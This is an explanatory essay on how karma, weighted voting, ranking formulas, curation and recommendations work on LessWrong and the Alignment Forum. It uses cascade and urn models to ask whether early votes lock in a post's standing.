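# Karma, voting and curation on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and whether early reception fixes an idea's standing

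## What LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are, and what karma is for

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started it in 2009. The AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site run by the LessWrong team, opened in 2018 for researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. Much alignment research is posted on one or both sites, where anyone can read it. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and an item's karma is its weighted upvotes minus its weighted downvotes. A user's karma is the total from everything they have written.

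The first votes on a post record what its first readers thought of it. Because karma partly decides which posts people see, those votes may also affect how many people read the post later and what those people expect to find. If that effect is strong, a handful of votes in the first hours could give two alignment posts of equal merit very different standing.

### Two sites, one database

Before LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in 2006. LessWrong explains in its FAQ that a site about rationality has so many AI posts because his essays attracted people interested in both subjects, and because studying artificial intelligence can teach us about how human minds reason. According to a short history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fiction and Scott Alexander, another of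 LessWrong's main authors, started his own blog. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site on new code in late 2017, and in 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit funded largely by donations.

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many users as in previous years and around 65% more sessions and page views. The amount of new content more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated text. Nobody can read all of it, so LessWrong relies on votes and moderators to sort it.

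Alignment researchers settled on a forum, when most sciences have journals, partly because the field had very little in writing. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, alignment in 2017 depended on private conversations with a few core researchers, and a newcomer relying on public material needed more than 200 hours to make any progress, if it was possible at all. By 2020, Lightcone says, 20 to 30 hours with the best LessWrong posts was enough. These are the team's own estimates, from a fundraising document. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was more measured in 2020. He thought the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

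Karma is also meant for quality control. At the launch in 2018, the LessWrong team told readers that two decades earlier it might have built up a conference or a journal, but that an online forum offered faster and more comprehensive peer review. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the team published in 2021, lists immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" among the advantages of a forum, and adds "peer review" in brackets after the latter. So the founders expected votes to do some of what referees do for a journal. But a referee usually reads a manuscript before publication and forms a view alone, whereas a voter on LessWrong reads a published post with the running total of other people's votes beside the title.

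Few people can post directly on the Alignment Forum. The team said it had 50 to 100 members in both 2018 and 2021, drawn from places such as DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Everyone else can submit work for approval or post on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Forum. This let several hundred researchers contribute about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in the Forum's first three years.

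LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a codebase, a database and user accounts. Oliver Habryka, then LessWrong's lead developer, set out the rules at the launch in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. Every post and comment on the Forum automatically appears on LessWrong as well, where it has two scores. The main score combines karma from both sites, and the second counts only the votes of people with standing on the Forum. Visitors to the Forum see only the second. A vote from someone with that standing changes both scores, so high scores on both are not independent evidence of a post's quality.

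### One post, from publication to the annual review

A researcher can publish a post on LessWrong, and a member of the Alignment Forum can promote it to that site. Each reader's vote adds or removes between 1 and 16 points, depending on the reader's own karma and whether the vote is normal or strong, according to a help page by jimrandomh and others. Moderators decide whether the post belongs on the front page, where its position depends on its karma and age. They also curate about three posts a week that they think are especially good, and send them to a mailing list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. At the end of the calendar year after a post is published, when it is between one and two years old, members can nominate it for the annual review, write assessments of it and vote on it again.

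The LessWrong team says the last stage, the annual review, exists so that the community can look at posts again after the "initial hype fades" and their flaws have had time to surface. The team evidently does not treat a post's first reception as final. It also compares the annual review to peer review, as it does ordinary voting.

### What a vote expresses

LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of, downvote what they want to see less of, and vote on the particular post or comment rather than its author. Taken literally, this makes a vote a request about what the site should contain, not a judgment that the post is true or a prediction that the idea will last. A reader could properly upvote an argument she thinks is mistaken if the mistake is instructive.

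People find it hard to keep "I want more of this" apart from "I agree with this", and in 2022 the LessWrong team gave agreement a separate vote. The team first tried this on a single post, describing two axes for comments. The overall vote records how the reader feels about the comment, whether it contributes to the conversation, and whether she wants more like it. The agreement vote records only whether she shares its position. With both votes, she can mark a comment as wrong but helpful, or as correct but poor. Agreement votes do not change anyone's karma, a rule the EA Forum repeated in its announcement when it adopted the feature about two months after LessWrong did.

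However, the second axis applies only to comments. An upvote on a post therefore looks the same whether the voter agrees with its conclusion or rejects the conclusion but values the careful work. Even on comments, voters answer three questions with a single overall vote.

A karma score therefore reflects several things, including voters' interest in the subject. Before the 2018 launch, the team asked people it had invited to the trial version how often they would want to see various kinds of content, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two and 2 meant once every three or four months. The 34 who replied gave theoretical alignment research an average of 4.4, work with machine-learning systems 4.2, and typical forecasting of advanced AI 2.2. If those people voted as the site asks, a forecasting post would have collected fewer points than a theory post of the same quality. The survey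 was small and tastes have probably shifted since, but scores will still reflect current tastes.

Karma also reflects approval. The fourth-highest post of December 2025 in the archive of LessWrong (2025) was Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal, at 310 points. Of eight consecutive posts from 1 and 2 December, LessWrong lists MIRI's fundraiser at 176 points, the next highest at 44, and five at 20 or fewer. Presumably few of those voters wanted to see more fundraisers, and they voted to support the organisations or because they thought other readers should see the appeal. Readers may also upvote a post because it is useful, even if it isn't new. A clear summary of known results, for example, can be worth a great deal to newcomers.

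Audience size also affects a post's score, even if every reader votes carefully, because karma is a sum and not an average. If 1,000 people read one post and 5% upvote it, while 100 people read another and 30% upvote it, then at one point per vote the first gets 50 points and the second gets 30, although readers of the second were six times as likely to upvote it. In a comment under the LessWrong FAQ, one user proposed correcting for this by sorting comments by upvotes per view. That would remove much of the effect of audience size, but the score would still mix interest, approval and usefulness.

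### Four reasons why early success may continue

Posts that do well in their first hours probably tend to have high scores later too. The simplest explanation is that the posts are good, and that early and later readers recognized this independently. In that case, early karma is like an opinion poll with a small sample, which is noisy but unbiased.

Voters may also influence each other. Herding means voting differently because of other people's visible votes. For example, a reader who finds a comment mediocre would normally not vote on it, but she sees that it has 30 points, assumes she has missed something, and upvotes it. Visible scores can also have the opposite effect. A reader who thinks 30 points is far too many may downvote a comment that she would have left alone at 3. Experiments are needed to find out which reaction is more common, and the answer may differ between sites.

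A third possibility is that votes bring a post more readers without influencing anyone's opinion. Posts with more votes stay higher on the page, where more people read them and some of those people vote. This is the simplest form of cumulative advantage, in which having more votes or attention now brings more later. Suppose two equally good posts each win one point from every twentieth reader. Three friends of one author happen to be online when her post appears and upvote it, so it starts at 4 points and the other at 1. The site keeps her post in view for longer, and it gets 600 further readers while the other gets 200. Her post ends at 34 points and the other at 11, so the gap has grown from 3 to 23 even though no reader copied another. The user who proposed counting upvotes per view had seen much the same pattern in comment threads, where good early comments stay at the top and keep collecting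 karma while good late ones go largely unnoticed.

Finally, readers who know the author may open a post because of the name on it, read it more charitably, and perhaps upvote it out of loyalty. Some of this is reasonable, because a writer's record is evidence about her next post and a busy reader shouldn't ignore it. Reputation distorts a score only to the extent that the same readers would have given the same text less karma without the name.

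Only herding, exposure and reputation could give early opinion more influence than a post's merit warrants. They need not do harm, since a ranking should show more people the posts that early voters favoured if those voters judged well. But if the first voters were few or unrepresentative, or their votes reflected luck, the same effects amplify their mistake.

Such a mistake may or may not last. Lock-in is an early difference in reception that persists and that later readers' judgment does not correct. The two posts in the example would show lock-in if, a year later, people read both carefully and thought them equally good, but the first still had three times the karma and a place on every reading list, while hardly anyone opened the second. If the annual review brought the second post level with the first, there would have been cumulative advantage but no lock-in.

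Something similar can happen without any votes. One user commented under the Alignment Forum's FAQ that when they came to the field in late 2021, they started with *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by two MIRI researchers, because it was first in the list of recommended introductions. They found it a confusing place to start. Others agreed that the list was out of date, and a member of the team replied that they had been meaning to revise it but had not got round to it. The user called their experience a single data point, and the team had drawn up the list itself, but the old order stayed in place even though readers had noticed the problem.

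The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The highest post of December 2025 was an essay by Yudkowsky, with 491 points. It may have been the best thing on the site that month, but it also had the founder's name on it and presumably spent days near the top of the page with a large number beside the title. An essay by Parv Mahajan about turning twenty came second, with 407, so a post can score highly without a founder's name. Early and late karma would go together under all four explanations, so even a strong correlation between them cannot separate merit from the rest. That requires evidence in which one of the four varies while the others stay fixed, such as a vote added at random or a post that readers judge without knowing who wrote it.

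## How votes decide what readers see

An upvote on LessWrong can bring a post more readers only by moving it up a list. How far the post moves depends on how many points the voter can give and how fast those points lose value as the post ages. Moderators decide whether the post appears on the main list, and a recommendation system now fills half of that list for many readers.

### What one vote is worth

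Readers click once to cast a normal vote and hold the click to cast a strong one. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a help page last updated in April 2024, gives the full scale of values for both.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
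| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Five users with 10,000 karma add 45 points to a post when they strong-upvote it, while five newcomers with 0 karma add only 5, because their normal and strong votes are both worth 1 point. Readers can tell these cases apart by hovering over the score, which shows the number of votes.

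Karma comes from other people's votes, so users whose past contributions were well received have stronger votes. A single post that reaches 250 points raises a new user's strong vote from 1 point to 4. The user can then give more points to writers they like, whose own votes become stronger as a result. But this feedback weakens as karma rises. Going from a 9-point strong vote to a 10-point one takes another 15,000 karma, and a strong vote less than triples between 1,000 and 500,000 karma.

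Normal votes gain less weight with karma than strong votes do. They once went up to 3 points, but LessWrong has capped them at 2 since February 2020, according to a user who spotted an outdated link in the FAQ. The choice between a normal and a strong vote therefore matters more than most differences in karma. Someone with 1,000 karma who always uses strong votes adds 6 points each time, three times the most that any user can add with a normal vote.

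Karma also gives authors moderation powers. With 50 points, they can delete comments on their own personal posts and ban people from commenting there, and with 2,000 they can do the same on their front-page posts. LessWrong automatically limits how often heavily downvoted people can post or comment.

Weighted votes also make it harder to compare scores across years. On the EA Forum, every vote counted for one point until late 2018, when the site introduced heavier votes and strong votes. A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* thought this explained a sharp rise in average karma around December 2018. As far as the commenter knew, the site never re-weighted the old votes, so an old comment there may have 13 points from exactly 13 votes.

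### The dispute over weighted votes

LessWrong's FAQ justifies the system briefly, saying that users who have earned the community's respect and trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. Most of the longer arguments come from the EA Forum. According to *EA Forum update: migrating to a new codebase*, the two sites ran exactly the same code with different settings until recently, and the vote values that EA Forum users mention match LessWrong's table. The arguments should therefore apply to LessWrong's rules, though perhaps less well to its members.

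Critics on the EA Forum worry mainly about groupthink. They argue that people whose posts fit the dominant view get more karma, gain heavier votes, and use them to upvote similar posts. Dissenting comments can be downvoted until the site hides them, and the people who wrote them may not post again. One critic pointed out that the users with the most karma are usually the most active and committed members, who are already more likely than others to share the community's beliefs, and the site then gives their votes more weight. Another reported that after they took a side in a heated argument, people downvoted their older writing. Because voting power depends on karma, this also weakened their votes.

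Both sites forbid mass downvoting, and LessWrong's moderators can ban offenders and reverse their votes. But moderators would struggle to detect a user who upvotes allies and downvotes opponents a few times a week.

Another objection is to how the site adds up votes. Suppose nine people give a comment normal upvotes worth 2 points each, and three people give it strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. The comment ends at −6, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. The nine could have used strong votes too, but they couldn't have known that a few people would outvote them. The EA Forum user who made up this example suggested that when the site decides whether to hide something, it should count at most a third of the votes on either side as strong.

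To show how karma and voting power could reinforce each other, another user imagined two factions, one of 67 people and one of 33, whose members upvote only their own side. With equal votes, the larger faction's comments get about twice as many points. If voting power rose in proportion to karma, the ratio would become 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, then 16 to 1. The user acknowledged that the real scale is much flatter. On LessWrong's table, if the larger faction's members had 5,000 karma each and their opponents had 2,500, their strong votes would be worth 8 points and 7 points respectively. For the larger faction, this weighting would increase its lead only from about 2 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. The user proposed basing voting power on how many different people had upvoted someone, so that a few loyal fans with heavy votes could not raise it very far.

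Defenders reply that the system makes moderation workable. One said they agreed with most of the negative scores they saw on posts, and that people with high karma generally had good judgment about what belongs on the site. Others said the system limits the influence of trolls and fake accounts and probably helped when the forum grew quickly in 2021 and 2022. A sceptic answered that a subreddit about Excel, with roughly three times the activity, gets by with volunteer moderators. But an Excel forum rarely faces anything like the collapse of FTX, the crypto exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, and one defender thought the voting system had to work in such weeks too.

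Some defenders also doubt that the entrenchment is real. They say that controversial posts on the EA Forum still change people's minds, that well-argued but unpopular ones still get plenty of upvotes, and that the highest-karma users disagree with each other on many issues. Their disagreement matters because heavy votes in different directions largely cancel out. But, as one critic noted, people who found the system intolerable may have left, which would make the views of those who stayed a biased sample.

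Critics and defenders of weighted voting both rely almost entirely on personal experience. One defender proposed checking whether the most upvoted posts agree with the views of the highest-karma users. It might be easier to recount the votes on old posts, with each vote worth one point, and see how much the posts' order changes. If the order barely changes, weighting has too little effect to be either a danger or a safeguard.

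### How the ranking formula works

LessWrong's list of new posts, called Latest, sorts them by a score that rises with karma and falls with age. The team gives the formula in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

Karma is the post's current total, and age is the time since it appeared. Without the constant b, the divisor would start near zero, and a minute-old post with a single point would rank above almost everything else. The exponent a sets how quickly posts sink. With a larger a, an ageing post needs more karma to hold its place.

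The team's description doesn't give the values of a and b. These illustrative figures assume that a is 1.15, b is 2 hours, and no post gets bonus points. A two-hour-old post with 20 karma has a score of 20 divided by 4^1.15, or about 4.1. A day-old post has a divisor of 26^1.15, or about 42, so it needs about 172 karma to tie.

Under the formula, heavier votes keep a post on the page longer. Suppose one post has 45 points and another has 5, as in the example of experienced users and newcomers above. If the second drops out of view after four hours, the first stays until it is about 38 hours old, even if nobody else votes on either. In practice, the first post would also collect new votes during those extra hours. The number depends partly on position bias, the tendency of items higher on a page to get more attention regardless of merit.

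The formula doesn't account for when a vote arrived, so ten points from the first hour and ten from the twentieth leave a day-old post with the same score. But the early points keep the post higher for the nineteen hours in between, while people can still see it and vote on it. The late points may arrive when the post is so far down that few people notice it move. Early votes can therefore have more influence than late ones, even though no rule favours them.

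The ranking formula also has no term for the author's karma, but an author with high karma still gets a head start. LessWrong automatically applies the author's own strong upvote to a new post, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points and a newcomer's starts at 1.

The team took the formula from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. According to its FAQ, the site divides a story's points by a power of the time since it was submitted, then adjusts for factors such as user flags, overheated discussions and moderators' decisions. In a copy of the ranking code posted online by the user n2n3 (2010), the formula subtracts 1 from the points, raises the result to the power 0.8, and divides that by the 1.8th power of the story's age in hours plus 2. With those numbers, a day-old story would need about 1,280 points to tie with a two-hour-old story that has 20.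 The code may have changed since 2010, but if the values assumed for LessWrong are anywhere near right, LessWrong posts sink far more slowly.

The version of Reddit's "hot" ranking that the site once made public takes the logarithm of a post's votes and adds a term for time, whereas Hacker News divides by one. Lobsters, a smaller computing site, uses the same general form as Reddit (Raykar, 2026, *How the Lobsters front page works*). With a logarithm, going from 1 vote to 10 helps a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so the first few voters have a great deal of power. On LessWrong, the fifth point raises the score by the same amount as the five-hundredth.

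A ranking formula can also combine a logarithm with steep decay. Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, divides the logarithm of a post's votes by roughly the same power of age as Hacker News, according to its documentation, *About ranking*. No realistic number of votes would then let a day-old post catch up with a two-hour-old post that has 20. The EA Forum has instead experimented with a "slower" home page for people who visit less often, which gives more weight to karma and less to recency.

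### Which posts enter the list, and when

By default, Latest includes only front-page posts. Moderators look at every new post and class it as spam, a personal blogpost or, if the author has allowed promotion, a front-page post. Front-page posts should be relevant to the site's main interests, have lasting value, and aim to explain rather than persuade. Readers can find personal blogposts on the author's profile, in the full archive, or by ticking a box on the home page.

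The team worked differently during LessWrong's open beta, when anyone could post straight to the front page and moderators moved a post off it only if it broke the site's norms, according to *1/9/2018 Update: Frontpage Views*. The team expected to change this as the number of users grew.

The criteria leave room for judgment. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was writing about Covid, some readers complained that they had missed his posts because they were not on the front page. The posts were topical and sometimes political, and the moderators disagreed about whether the real test was lasting value or the avoidance of politics. Personal blogposts were kept off the default list however much karma they had. One moderator considered instead ranking them as if they had 50 fewer points, so that a post readers liked enough could still reach the list.

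Approval also takes time, and the delay can lower a post's ranking. Suppose a post has 5 karma and a moderator approves it 12 hours after publication. If the ranking counts its age from publication, then under the assumed values it would need about 47 karma to appear where a brand-new post with 5 would. One author, who had asked moderators to reconsider about half a dozen posts, thought a post could lose around half its karma this way.

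Starting the clock at approval would fix this, but a member of the team explained that it would create the opposite unfairness. Readers who have chosen to see personal blogposts can vote on a post while it waits, so it would enter the front page with karma and an age of zero, ahead of posts that moderators approved at once. Users suggested resetting the clock only for posts with little karma, or delaying publication until someone had reviewed the post. The team member said he had no great solution and mostly hoped for an automatic classifier that could approve posts almost immediately, if its error rate fell far enough.

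A post's rank also depends on its topic. Readers can raise or lower the karma that the ranking counts for posts with a given tag. By default, LessWrong boosts posts about rationality and "world modeling", its label for posts about how the world works, so an alignment post needs more karma than a rationality post of the same age to rank equally. LessWrong introduced the boost when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else.

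The EA Forum similarly adjusts the scores of posts about its own community. It used to subtract 25 points, but this had less effect as typical scores rose over the years, so the forum switched to a percentage, which was 50% for new and logged-out readers. A fixed adjustment also has the largest effect on new posts, which usually have few points. Adding 25 points multiplies a score of 5 by six but raises a score of 100 by only a quarter.

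### Curation, recommendations and the feed

A curated post gets a second period of attention that does not depend on the ranking formula. Moderators choose only from front-page posts and usually explain the choice in a short comment. The three most recent curated posts have their own place on the home page. Typically more than half of the mailing list's subscribers, over 15,000 people, open the email with a curated post. The published criteria set no karma threshold, so moderators can choose a good post that voters overlooked, though presumably they notice a post more easily when it has a high score. The EA Forum has tried a similar approach with *The featured page*, a home page of posts hand-picked by its team, alongside the usual list of new and upvoted ones.

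LessWrong later reduced the role of the ranking formula. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* announced that half of the posts on the main list would still come from Latest, while a recommendation engine would choose the other half for each reader. The engine uses what people click on, which posts they read as far as the comments, and how they vote. The team does not know exactly how the engine chooses, because it runs on an outside company's service, Recombee. After an early version drifted towards clickbait, the team required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old, 30% to be between 30 days and a year old, and 20% to be less than 30 days old. About a quarter of the whole list is therefore more than a year old.

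The team's reason was that LessWrong aims to be timeless, while the Hacker News formula shows people almost only recent posts. The most important posts for a newcomer to read are unlikely to be from the past two weeks.

The change probably weakens lock-in in some ways and strengthens it in others. An older post can now come back into view without new votes, which gives readers a chance to correct a poor first reception. But the engine learns from clicks and votes, so it may favour posts that did well the first time. When the team began testing recommendations, several users warned of self-reinforcing loops and of selection that nobody could inspect. New posts also compete for fewer places. If the list has 15 rows, as one user counted, only seven or eight now come from Latest, so a small difference in early karma is more likely to decide which new posts appear there.

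The team acknowledged that personal recommendations also have a drawback for shared knowledge. When everyone saw the same list, authors knew roughly what a vote did, and readers could assume that others had at least seen the same titles. With personalized lists, authors are less sure of a vote's effect and readers are less sure of what others have seen. Partly for this reason, the team kept half the list the same for everyone, and it expected curated posts to help too.

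Lower on the home page, the Recent Discussion section showed the latest comments purely by time, so a single new comment was enough to make an old or low-karma post visible again. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* presents the team's possible replacement, a scrolling feed that mixes posts, comment threads and other material. Readers can adjust how much they see from each source, and the feed favours people they follow. Some of its suggested posts come from the same engine as Enriched.

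Some of the first users disliked the feed. One preferred the old section because its comments were varied and fresh, and because there was no algorithm to wonder about. Another wanted to remove all randomness and see each source in chronological order. A team member replied that the Following option was meant for avoiding the algorithm, and that he was working on a more transparent version that would score items openly and stop sampling them at random. At launch, readers had to opt in to the feed, though the team also ran a test, which it later ended, that showed the feed to some visitors who hadn't opted in.

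As of October 2026, the announcement about Enriched is the latest public statement of a default for the post list, so it is the best guide to what logged-in readers see if they have never changed tabs. At the time of the announcement, logged-out readers got Latest, and the team planned to move them to Enriched later. The team has since converted the whole site to a new framework, and details may have changed in the process.

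### How LessWrong posts reach the Alignment Forum

Karma does not trigger promotion to the Alignment Forum, where a post gets a second score and a more expert audience. The team told a user that any Forum member could suggest a LessWrong post for promotion, but only eight people could move a post by a non-member. Most suggestions went to one moderator, Vaniver, who had the final say. Comments were easier to promote because any member could move one, and a member's reply on the Forum brought the original comment across automatically.

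The user who asked had found the results arbitrary because moderators had promoted his comparison of decision theories but passed over three other posts that he considered more relevant to alignment. He couldn't tell whether every moderator had read and rejected those posts or nobody had looked at them. The team thought the second was more likely and said it could probably do better. One person who could promote posts admitted that he did it "pretty haphazardly" and might never have promoted a post he didn't already know about. If that was typical, authors whom the moderators knew had a better chance, regardless of the quality of their posts.

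Other critics said that the Forum was more closed than an academic journal, because anyone can submit a paper to a journal. A member of the team disagreed, saying that posting on LessWrong and perhaps messaging an administrator is much less work than submitting a paper. But one researcher had never seen LessWrong posts as submissions, because he saw no sign that anyone was carefully deciding on each one. The Forum's pinned FAQ explained the arrangement, but one member who read the site regularly had never noticed it, and an outsider could easily have missed it too.

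Another user complained that decent AI posts got lost on LessWrong while the Forum would not let them post at all, and listed several posts they thought deserved more attention. Someone else had read one of these and thought it was bad. The user crossed it off the list but kept defending another. A low score may mean that readers rejected a post or that hardly anyone opened it, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. A LessWrong post with no Alignment Forum score is ambiguous in the same way. Experts may have considered it and decided against it, but according to the moderators it is more likely that none of them looked at it.

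## Models of how early votes could fix a post's standing

Whether a post can recover from a bad start depends on how later readers respond to earlier votes. Economists and mathematicians have studied this kind of process with simple models. In information cascade models, people copy each other's judgments. In Pólya urn models, votes attract more votes without anyone judging the post. A third kind of model adds differences in appeal, quality and position on the page.

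### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people ignore their own opinion because the choices they have seen outweigh it. The economist Abhijit Banerjee described such a process in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the simplest version in the latter paper, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, an impression that is right with probability p, and sees what everyone before them chose, but not why. Everyone reasons correctly, wants only to choose well, and tosses a coin if their evidence is evenly balanced.

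On a forum, adopting could mean upvoting and rejecting could mean downvoting. Suppose a post is good and each reader's impression is right 70% of the time.

1. The first reader follows her own impression, so she upvotes with probability 0.7 and downvotes with probability 0.3.
2. The second reader can work out the first reader's impression from her vote. If his own agrees, he votes the same way. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance of two upvotes is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, and the chance of two downvotes is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. The votes split with probability 0.21.
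3. After two upvotes, the third reader upvotes whatever she thinks. Even if her own impression is bad, the post is still good with probability (1 + p)/3, or about 57%. Her vote therefore reveals nothing, and the fourth reader faces the same choice as she did, as does everyone after him. Two downvotes have the opposite effect.
4. After a split, the evidence cancels out and the third reader starts again from the first step.

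The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. It is right about 75% of the time, hardly better than one reader alone. If 25 such readers voted without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

A lead of two votes is enough to start a cascade. Ohio State University lecture notes on *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* compare this to deuce in tennis. If each voter's private impression is right 70% of the time, there is a 96% chance that one side leads by two by the fourth vote. The order of the impressions also matters, since two good ones followed by two bad ones produce endless upvotes, while the reverse order produces endless downvotes.

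A slightly better-informed first voter can make the result worse. If her impressions are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, every later voter defers to her. The crowd is then right 71% of the time, instead of the 75% it would reach if her impressions were also right 70% of the time. An early comment from a respected researcher might have this effect on an alignment post.

But a single piece of public evidence can break a cascade, because the cascade reflects the evidence of only the first few people, however many have joined it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when each person's signal is right 75% of the time, the chance of a correct cascade by the thousandth person rises from 81% to 98% if about ten public signals appear along the way. The model therefore predicts quick agreement that is often wrong but easy to overturn.

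Banerjee's version differs in several ways, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues. People choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which brings a reward, and some people have no private signal. Since a near miss brings no reward, they do better to copy someone's exact choice than to pick one close to it. This is perhaps more like choosing which post to read from a long list than voting on a post.

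### How well cascades fit a forum

Voters on LessWrong see a running total but not the order of the votes. In the simple model the order doesn't matter, because the next person needs to know only the difference between past adoptions and rejections. Karma is a less exact summary because votes have different weights.

Readers can also abstain, and most probably do. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues covers models in which people see how many others adopted something but not how many rejected it. If they also don't know how many people came before them, only a cascade of adoption is possible, and in a large enough crowd one always starts, whether what they adopt is good or bad. If they have some idea of how many came before them, they can infer rejection from a low count, so cascades of rejection are possible too. LessWrong shows a post's age, so a reader who sees 3 points on a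 two-day-old post can guess, perhaps wrongly, that many people saw it and chose not to upvote it.

Comments should make wrong cascades less likely, because commenters can give reasons. If everyone could see everyone else's private evidence, the crowd would eventually get the answer right. But partial sharing may not be enough. In one model in the survey, wrong cascades still form and can last forever even though each person learns the private signal of the person just before them. Readers of a comment thread can learn more than this, because comments stay visible to everyone, but only if they read that far.

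The time it takes to read a post could make cascades worse. In the simple model, if a private signal takes even a little effort to get, nobody after the first person bothers to get one, because it could not change their choice. The same could happen to a long technical post if people use its score to decide whether to read it. But many people read for reasons other than voting, and they form an impression anyway.

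A wider choice of votes may help. In one of the survey's calculations, with 70% signals, going from three evenly spaced options to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. LessWrong also has five options, counting abstention, but later readers see only the sum, so they can't tell how strongly each person felt.

The prediction that cascades are fragile depends on people knowing that others may have copied earlier voters. If each reader treats 80 upvotes as 80 independent opinions, the crowd can become more and more certain of a mistake. A critical comment that would break a cascade among perfectly rational readers might then have little effect.

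### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn can start with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the balls stand for votes on two equally good posts, each new vote goes to a post with a probability equal to its current share of the votes. This voting rule would hold even if readers learned nothing from one another, as long as they came across each post in proportion to its votes.

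The chance of drawing red three times in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The chances of drawing two reds, one red or no reds, in any order, are also 1/4 each. For any number of draws, every possible split is equally likely. In the long run, half of all such pairs of identical posts would end with one post holding at least three quarters of the votes.

The shares settle as the urn fills, and once it holds 100 balls, another one changes the red share by less than a percentage point. But where they settle depends on chance, mostly in the first few draws. If one post starts with 4 votes and the other with 1, the leader ends with 80% of the votes on average, and the other post ends ahead one time in 16. If two posts already have 50 votes each, three extra votes for one of them raise its expected share only to about 51%.

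An urn produces stable differences that don't reflect merit, whereas a cascade produces a consensus that new evidence can suddenly reverse. The urn model is too simple for a forum because it leaves out post quality, downvotes and ageing. Taken literally, it predicts that a post starting with 9 points from its author's automatic upvote would get, on average, 90% of the votes against an equally good post that started with 1. Readers presumably don't respond to the automatic upvote that strongly.

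### Appeal, visibility and age

Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, studied markets where people can try a product before buying it. On a forum, trying corresponds to opening a post and buying to upvoting it. This suits voters who abstain, because a reader can open a post and do nothing. The chance that the next vote goes to a particular post is proportional to

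visibility × quality × (votes so far)^r

Visibility depends on the post's position on the page, and quality is the chance that someone who opens it will upvote it. Appeal is how attractive the title or author's name is at first, and it sets the starting number of votes. The exponent r measures how strongly past votes attract new ones. When r is 0, past votes have no effect. When r is 1 and the posts have equal quality and visibility, the model becomes a Pólya urn.

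If positions stay fixed, the effect of early luck fades when r is below 1 but lasts when r is above 1, in which case one product typically takes the whole market. The table shows two posts of equal quality and visibility, one starting with 4 votes and the other with 1, and leaves out random variation.

| r | Leader's votes | Other post's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 81 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 |
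| 1.5 | 100 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 |

At r = 0.5, for example, the square roots of the two vote counts grow by equal amounts. When the leader goes from 4 votes to 100, the square root of its count rises by 8, from 2 to 10. The square root of the other post's count also rises by 8, from 1 to 9, so that post goes from 1 vote to 81.

Maldonado and colleagues' model has no ageing, but forum posts lose visibility as they get older. If the two posts are the same age and lose visibility together, ageing determines when they stop gaining votes. At r = 0.5, the trailing post would reach 361 votes by the time the leader had 400, or 90% of the leader's total. If both drop out of view when the leader has 100, the trailing post stays at 81%. Some of the effect of early luck can therefore last even when r is below 1, because the posts drop out of view before it has died out. Ageing also limits the leader's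 advantage when r is above 1, since no post stays on top long enough to take all the votes.

Quality also matters in this model. If r is 0.5 and readers upvote one post 6% of the time and another 4% of the time, the better post ends up with 69% of the votes, whichever led at first. But if the worse post has twice the visibility throughout, it ends up with 64% of the votes, so a lasting advantage in visibility can outweigh quality even when early luck cannot.

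A post's position on LessWrong depends on its karma, so a vote can help it both by raising its visible score and by moving it up the page. If the visible score alone gave an r of 0.5 and visibility rose with the 0.7th power of votes, the combined exponent would be 1.2. Together the two effects would make early luck last, though neither would alone. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody in this literature has estimated r for LessWrong.

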